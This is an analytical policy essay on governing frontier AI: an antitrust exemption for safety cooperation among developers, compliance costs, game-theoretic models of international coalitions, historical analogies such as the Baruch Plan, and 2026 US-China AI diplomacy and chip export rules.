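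The list covers theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of human control; dangerous self-improvement; and some kinds of unauthorised access. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action had another purpose. It would also need internal controls on how it used what it received.

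Suppose three developers discover that their next models can all design a dangerous virus. Under the bill they could agree to wait ninety days, provided they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the limits they planned. They wouldn't need the department's approval, but the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

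Two details would worry a smaller competitor. The bill's exemption for sharing information expressly excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts, but its exemption for agreements to delay has no such list. The exclusive-purpose test would probably rule out most of them anyway, though a company would have to litigate to find out. The notices would also be secret, so a competitor might not know that an agreement existed. Secrecy makes sense while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed, but the bill sets no date for making the notices public.

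The best argument for the bill is that legal uncertainty stops useful cooperation that the law would probably allow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. American companies suspect Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale through false accounts, and each company sees only part of the pattern. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that, because of competition law, its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it.

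The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, which made matters less clear. A company can ask the agencies about a particular plan, but an answer often takes months. Just Security's contributors worked on a forerunner of the bill and advised its sponsors, so they aren't neutral, though the Forum's testimony supports them on this point.

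The argument about delays is also strong. If three companies would each like to give the government ninety days to test a model but fear losing customers to the others, only an agreement lets them all do it. Congress could get the same result by requiring ninety days of testing from everyone, and the companies would then need no exemption for agreeing among themselves.

### Ferguson's objection and the replies

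Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from competition. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the main antitrust risks were in the supply of chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The two positions are consistent, since he would have little reason to let companies that are competing hard agree to slow down.

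His argument depends on the agreement and the entry rules working in combination. If three developers agree to wait six months and nobody else has to, a newcomer gets six months to catch up, so the agreement alone is a poor way to exclude rivals. If the law also requires the newcomer to pass tests that the same three companies designed, the newcomer may lose that chance. A regulator should therefore examine the agreement and the entry rules together, even if they come from different bills.

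Other critics think no exemption is needed. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work and that companies can make their products safe without coordinating. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, pointed to existing laws against dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who was heading the division in September, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

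They are probably right about most exchanges of safety information, and new guidance from the agencies would resolve much of the remaining doubt. But guidance can't stop private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. On 18 September, about a week after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) of agreeing to slow development. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the complaint relies on the essay and on other executives' public endorsements of it. The claim may fail because publicly agreeing with an essay is not the same as making a binding deal, but company lawyers will still take note of it.

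Kanter's other point is less convincing. In the earlier example of two companies competing for a market, each did better by skipping its safety tests, whatever the other did. Courts could remove that incentive by making a careless company pay for the damage its accidents caused, but this would work poorly for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

### The cost of complying

Rules can protect large companies even when nobody intends it, because much of the cost of complying doesn't grow with the size of the business. Suppose assessments, secure equipment and specialist staff cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, but 4% for one earning $500 million, and a start-up without revenue has to raise the whole amount from investors.

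In response, the companies propose to exempt small developers. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment by licensed organisations only for developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. These thresholds count strongly against the charge that such laws would crush start-ups, since the founding companies would bear nearly all of the cost at first.

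Start-ups may run into trouble as they grow. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter from Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of approved assessors could work like a ban. If qualified assessors could do fifty assessments a year and six large developers booked eight each, everyone else would share the remaining two. The bill accounts for this risk by requiring Congress's auditors to review the assessor market every year. A deadline like the one in OpenAI's plan for CAISI would also keep a queue from becoming a ban, though some releases would go untested.

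Unlike companies that run closed services, developers of open-weight models can't monitor how every user behaves or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A standard that required both would exclude open models even if it didn't mention them. 李 reports that some in the industry fear SAFA will become such a barrier and leave open-model developers with little part in writing the standards.

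In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a standards association might approve plastic conduit for more buildings. They signed up 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the association's annual meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. A jury found that the companies had restrained trade, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat their conduct as protected lobbying.

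The safety argument against open models may well be stronger than the one against plastic pipes, since anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. But a standard could address that danger directly by limiting what a model helps people do after a skilled tester has spent, say, $100,000 trying to remove its protections. Closed developers might have to pass the same test, since someone could steal their weights. Some open models would fail, but because of what they could do rather than how their developers distributed them.

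### Signs of restraint and signs of protection

The first thing to look for is a decision that costs a founder a lot of money. If SAFA made Google delay a major model and Google complied, that would be better evidence of restraint than any number of published standards. If SAFA never made such a decision, that would be harder to interpret, because the founders might just be careful.

King and Lenox's comparison would be more informative, but there are too few frontier developers to repeat it properly. Researchers could still compare how quickly members and non-members fix faults that outside testers report. This speed would be a better measure than the number of incidents each company announces.

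Bias against newcomers is easier to test. Researchers could write realistic safety files for fictional models and send them to qualified assessors, with some copies naming a founder as the developer and others naming an unknown company. If assessors approved 60% of the copies naming a founder and 40% of those naming an unknown company, about 95 reviews of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The assessors would have to agree in advance to receive some fictional files without being told which ones.

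Such a test wouldn't detect bias in the standards themselves, because assessors would apply them equally to everyone. To find that bias, researchers would need the drafts of the standards, the members' votes and the models' test results. If the members repeatedly chose limits that their own models just met and an open competitor just missed, they should have to explain each choice. Christie and Schultz could expose the Nasdaq dealers because the prices were public. Outsiders would have no similar evidence if an AI body kept its votes and test results secret.

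## Whether the strongest states join and stay

No law can make the United States or China join an international body, whereas American law leaves brokerage firms almost no choice but to join FINRA. Each country will therefore stay only while it expects to do better inside than outside. This requirement, called the participation condition, is hard to meet because an outsider benefits from the safety that members' restraint produces without contributing to it.

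### Barrett's self-enforcing agreements

The economist Scott Barrett asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) how many countries would stay in a treaty that nobody could enforce. A simplified version of his reasoning fits AI testing quite well. Suppose there are twenty states, and each state that exercises restraint loses 10 units but gives every state, itself included, 3. A state acting alone would lose 10 to gain 3, so it does nothing. If $k$ states form a coalition, each member nets $3k - 10$ and each outsider gets $3k$.

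| Members | Each member nets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0, because the other two stop |
| 4 | 2 | 0, because the other three stop |
| 5 | 5 | 12, because the other four carry on |
| 20 | 50 | 57, because the other nineteen carry on |

A coalition of four states can hold together. Each member nets 2, and if one left, the remaining three would each net −1 and stop restraining themselves, so the state that left would lose the 2. A fifth member would net 5 by staying but 12 by leaving, so it would leave. The coalition of four produces a total gain of 200 across the twenty states, compared with 1,000 if all twenty restrained themselves.

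Making cooperation more valuable makes this worse. If restraint gave every state 6 instead of 3, two members would be enough to make a coalition worthwhile, and a third would leave because the other two would continue without it. The total gain would be 220 out of a possible 2,200.

In Barrett's full model, countries choose how much to restrain themselves. He concluded that a treaty keeps many members mainly when it achieves little more than they would have done anyway. He reached much the same conclusion for countries that meet repeatedly and can punish deserters, because punishment also hurts the punishers and they are tempted to forgive. The testing rule in the argument for an international authority put a burden of 5 on a state and gave each of twenty states a benefit of 1. For that rule, the simplified version of Barrett's model predicts a coalition of only five or six states.

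Members can improve these odds by penalizing states that stay outside. In the first example, a state that leaves saves 10 and loses the 3 it gained from its own restraint, so any penalty above 7 would keep it in, whatever the coalition's size. Members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade ozone-destroying chemicals with outsiders, and eventually every country joined. Belfield's proposed ban on chip exports would work the same way.

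States can also write a treaty to take effect only once enough of them have joined, so that none restrains itself while a rival doesn't. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only once forty-four named states have ratified it, which protects each from being the only one to comply but also lets any of them block the treaty. The United States and China signed but never ratified, so the treaty has never entered into force, although its organisation runs a network of monitoring stations around the world.

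### When two states matter most

Barrett assumed that all countries were alike, which is a bad assumption for frontier AI. Suppose restraint everywhere would be worth 60 to each of the twenty states, with American restraint providing 36 of this, Chinese restraint 18, and restraint by the other eighteen states 6 in total. If those eighteen made an agreement and kept it, each state would get a tenth of the available protection. These shares are invented, but the real ones are probably about as unequal.

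Inequality can also make a bargain easier. If the United States gave up 60 through restraint, its net loss from acting alone would be 24. The other nineteen states would gain 684 in total, so they could offset that loss by giving up less than 1.3 each. They might offer energy, chipmaking equipment or market access instead of money, though each would prefer that the others provide the compensation.

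China's restraint could matter more than any payment. Suppose half the American cost of 60 comes from the fear that China will catch up. If China restrained itself too, and Washington could verify it, the cost would fall to 30. That is less than the 36 that the United States gains from its own restraint, so it would have reason to join without payment. Without verification, the cost would stay at 60.

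### Experiments on joining a sanctioning body

Under some conditions, people in laboratories do rather better than Barrett's theory predicts. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, reports experiments in which eight students each received 25 tokens a round. They could put the tokens into a safe account with a fixed return, or into a shared resource that paid well until the group overused it.

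Groups of students who could neither talk to nor fine one another earned 21% of the maximum net return from the shared resource. Groups that could pay to fine one another but couldn't talk earned 37%, or only 9% after subtracting the fines and fees. Groups that discussed the problem once and chose to have fines earned 93%, or 90% after those costs. Groups that also discussed it once but decided against fines earned 56%.

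Only a few groups had that choice, and those that voted for fines may already have been more cooperative. The students also punished each other directly, so the experiment is better evidence about punishment among peers than about a central body.

Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl tested something closer to a central body in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). They put people in groups of four, where each token contributed gave every group member 0.4 tokens in one version and 0.65 in another. Before contributing, people could volunteer for an organisation that would punish any of its members who held tokens back. The organisation formed only if all the volunteers then agreed to it.

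With 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, everyone ends with 32 if all four contribute everything. If only three do, they end with 24 each and the outsider with 44. The three still do better than the 20 each would have without an organisation, so if they were purely selfish they should go ahead. But the volunteers usually voted down an organisation that left somebody out, and most of the organisations they created included all four people. They may have disliked being exploited, or hoped that refusing would push the outsider to join in a later round.

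This suggests that a body that includes every major power is more realistic than Barrett's arithmetic implies. It also suggests that states willing to join might refuse to go ahead if the United States or China stayed out, even when a smaller body would leave them better off.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose, in each of thirty rounds, between a group whose members could punish or reward each other and one whose members couldn't. Just over a third chose the first group initially, and more than nine-tenths did by the end. However, contributions benefited only people in the same group. The result is therefore more encouraging for a compute pool, which can reserve its machines for members, than for a testing regime, because everyone benefits when a state keeps a dangerous model off the market.

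In all three experiments, the players were equals, they played for small sums, and none could ignore a penalty. Researchers could bring the game closer to AI coordination between states by giving one player half the tokens and the right to refuse penalties. If the others still formed a working organisation that included that player, the laboratory evidence would be much more relevant to the United States and China.

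### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to put its most powerful technology under international ownership. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control uranium mines, enrichment plants and other dangerous facilities worldwide. The committee thought this would be easier to enforce than a system of inspection alone, because any mine or plant outside the authority's control would itself be illegal.

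Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union could veto any other punishment in the Security Council, and it expected the Western countries to outvote it in the new authority. It thought that giving up the veto would mean handing its atomic industry to its opponents.

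The two governments also disagreed about who should move first. Baruch wanted the authority and its inspections in place before the United States gave up its bombs, of which it had fewer than a dozen. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then settle the controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and factories while the United States still had the bomb. The United States would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb program, which was already under way.

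At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one before Baruch spoke, so perhaps no wording of the plan would have persuaded him to accept it.

The dispute over timing could easily recur with AI. China might have to open its data centres before the United States relaxed its chip controls, or the reverse. Taking turns in smaller steps would reduce the risk of going first. If each side has to give up something worth 100 all at once, the side that goes first could lose 100 with nothing in return, but if they alternate in ten steps of 10, either side can stop after losing 10. This works less well when one step matters more than the rest, as giving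 up the last American bombs would have.

### Who signed what

Three texts from the autumn of 2026 show how much governments and companies have been willing to agree to. A dash in the table means the text wasn't open to that kind of party.

| | Leaders' call, 21 September (at launch) | White House Accord, 29 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | No |
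| China | No | – | No |
| France | No | – | Yes |
| Britain | No | – | Lists conflict |
| Japan, Sierra Leone | No | – | Lists conflict |
| Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain | Yes | – | Yes |
| Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and ten others | Yes | – | No |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | – | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | – | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face | – | No | Yes |

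Support for the leaders' call had grown to more than thirty leaders by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). But neither of the two countries with the most frontier developers signed either international text. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting but did not sign.

Even the list of Paris signatories is uncertain. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits those three, leaving six, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. All three countries attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch may have counted participants as signatories. They may also have included late endorsements,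 since the declaration remained open.

The two published texts also differ. In the Dutch version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits "verification" from the same sentence. The omission could be a drafting mistake, but states have found verification the hardest task to accept, so somebody may have objected to the word.

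### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump thinks the United States should stay ahead and that foreign rules would get in the way. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said his country opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At home he prefers companies to police themselves. As Crowell & Moring point out, the Accord says only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time". From this position, an international authority looks like a way for countries without frontier developers to gain a say over American developers.

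President Xi talks about safety more readily. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that he told Trump the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control. That statement doesn't commit China to admitting inspectors. China also opposes American limits on chips, and from its point of view, a country that withholds chips is in a poor position to ask for inspections of them.

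In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They announced the dialogue under different names, which each side can tolerate, but the name was the easiest thing they had to agree on. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

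Bessent described a more practical agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Sharing methods would be a sensible start because it reveals much less than sharing models and might one day help each country understand the other's results.

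The Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, although the Chinese account promised closer cooperation on AI. The following day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

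It is unclear how much further human control of military AI would extend. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions" and then to autonomy in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break a rule covering any military decision but not one covering only major actions. The Chinese news agency's account, as Rediff quotes it, refers only to human control of AI in general. Neither country could easily check the other's weapons software.

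Trump and Xi were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AI safety talks that depend on the two leaders' good relations could stop quickly if the truce ended.

### Chips and export licences

A government that can't be outvoted may also be a supplier that others depend on. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. American export rules cover many chips made abroad because their manufacturers use American technology. Where the rules require a licence, the seller must apply to the Commerce Department, which can refuse, attach conditions or take a long time to answer.

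A shared pool outside the United States would therefore need American permission to grow, even if no American sat on its board. Suppose it owns 100,000 chips that last four years and replaces a quarter of them each year. If Washington stopped granting licences, the pool would have 75,000 working chips after one year and 50,000 after two. Its members would know that their decisions could affect whether Washington licensed the next delivery.

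US chip export rules also change often. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a scheme that would have given eighteen partners nearly free access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. Germany was among the eighteen but Poland and Portugal weren't, which would have complicated a joint European compute pool. The Trump administration dropped the scheme that May, just before companies had to comply.

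On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued another rule, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States. If that account is right, exporters would need a licence to supply a pool owned by Singapore and Brazil, but not to supply an American company in the same country. Eight weeks before the rule, Singapore had signed the leaders' call for an international institution.

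US officials disagree on how firmly to restrict sales to China. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some of them, while Trump suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. A chip ban works as a penalty for staying outside a treaty only if states believe it will end when they comply. If licences depend on trade talks or quarrels in Washington, a state has less reason to accept inspections in the hope of getting chips.

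China can also withhold supplies. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. But the United States has by far the most leverage, and nobody can use American export licences to hold the United States to an agreement.

### Access to the middle powers' markets

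Developers also need customers. In the commentary that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that middle powers should use access to their markets as leverage. These countries, such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU, have large markets but few frontier developers. Under the proposal, they would admit a model only if it had passed mandatory pre-release testing and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and prepare common limits for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

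The threat of being shut out of these markets could influence American companies even if the US government didn't sign. A developer that earns ten times as much from these markets as the tests cost should comply if it thinks the chance of being shut out is more than 10%. The threat would have little effect on a Chinese developer that earned nearly all its revenue at home, or on one that gave its models away for anyone to download.

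Even one country acting alone has got a developer to make small changes. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there at the end of March 2023. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. But these changes required little of OpenAI. In July 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its new models that could process images, because it considered European rules too unpredictable. A developer may respond to demanding tests by leaving, at least for a time, and the country's businesses would then have to do without the model.

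The middle powers would also have to stay united. Suppose five of them block a model and each loses 4 in productivity. Any one of them could let the model in, avoid that loss and perhaps attract companies from the other four, which is Barrett's problem again. It would be easier to solve if the members tested models jointly and one member's approval counted for all, because companies would then benefit too.

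American retaliation is probably the greater danger. In August 2025 Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries that regulated or taxed American technology companies. A government that planned to require testing for market access might therefore lose chips for its own data centres. The EU might withstand this because it is a huge market and home to ASML. Brazil or South Africa would find it much harder alone.

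The coalition doesn't exist yet. Of the countries LaForge and Orr name, only South Africa and some EU members were among the first to sign the leaders' call. To prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, the middle powers would also have to make sales conditional on how developers handle unreleased models.

### Signs that an agreement binds a great power

Outsiders can learn little about a state's commitment from its signature if the agreement only requires what the state had already planned to do. They would have much better evidence if the state obeyed, to its own disadvantage, a decision it had opposed from a body it didn't control.

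World Trade Organization rules bound the United States for years, until it disabled the organisation's appeals court without leaving. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them in November 2003. The EU was ready to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December. He might have ignored the ruling without that threat. Later administrations blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the WTO has had too few to hear an appeal.

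Two rival great powers have accepted inspection under an arms control agreement. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The obligations were roughly equal, and either side could stop if the other cheated. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating the treaty, so even a successful agreement between rivals may need replacing when one of them no longer supports it.

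For AI, the equivalent would be an American company delaying a major model, with Washington's support, because foreign evaluators had found a fault. In China, it would be inspectors choosing which data centre to visit and being let in. An incident report could provide evidence sooner. A government that used the new channel to warn the other about an embarrassing accident before journalists found out would show more commitment than it would by signing another summit statement. The channel's first messages may be secret, though, so outsiders might not learn of them for years.

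American domestic law would also offer some evidence of whether the United States would keep its commitments. A president can sign an agreement such as the Accord without Congress, and a successor can drop it. A statute requiring developers to admit international evaluators would last until Congress repealed it, and companies could go to court if an agency ignored its terms. Chinese law gives outsiders less assurance because the courts answer to the Communist Party, so outsiders would have to rely more on China's conduct.

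The terms for leaving also matter. A state can withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a state could give notice on the day it began a three-month training run and be free of its obligations when the model was ready. A longer notice period would help, particularly if inspectors stayed until it ended and the departing state lost its share of a common compute pool. Accepting such terms would be a real concession for a great power, and its negotiators would probably resist them more than any statement about keeping AI under human control.
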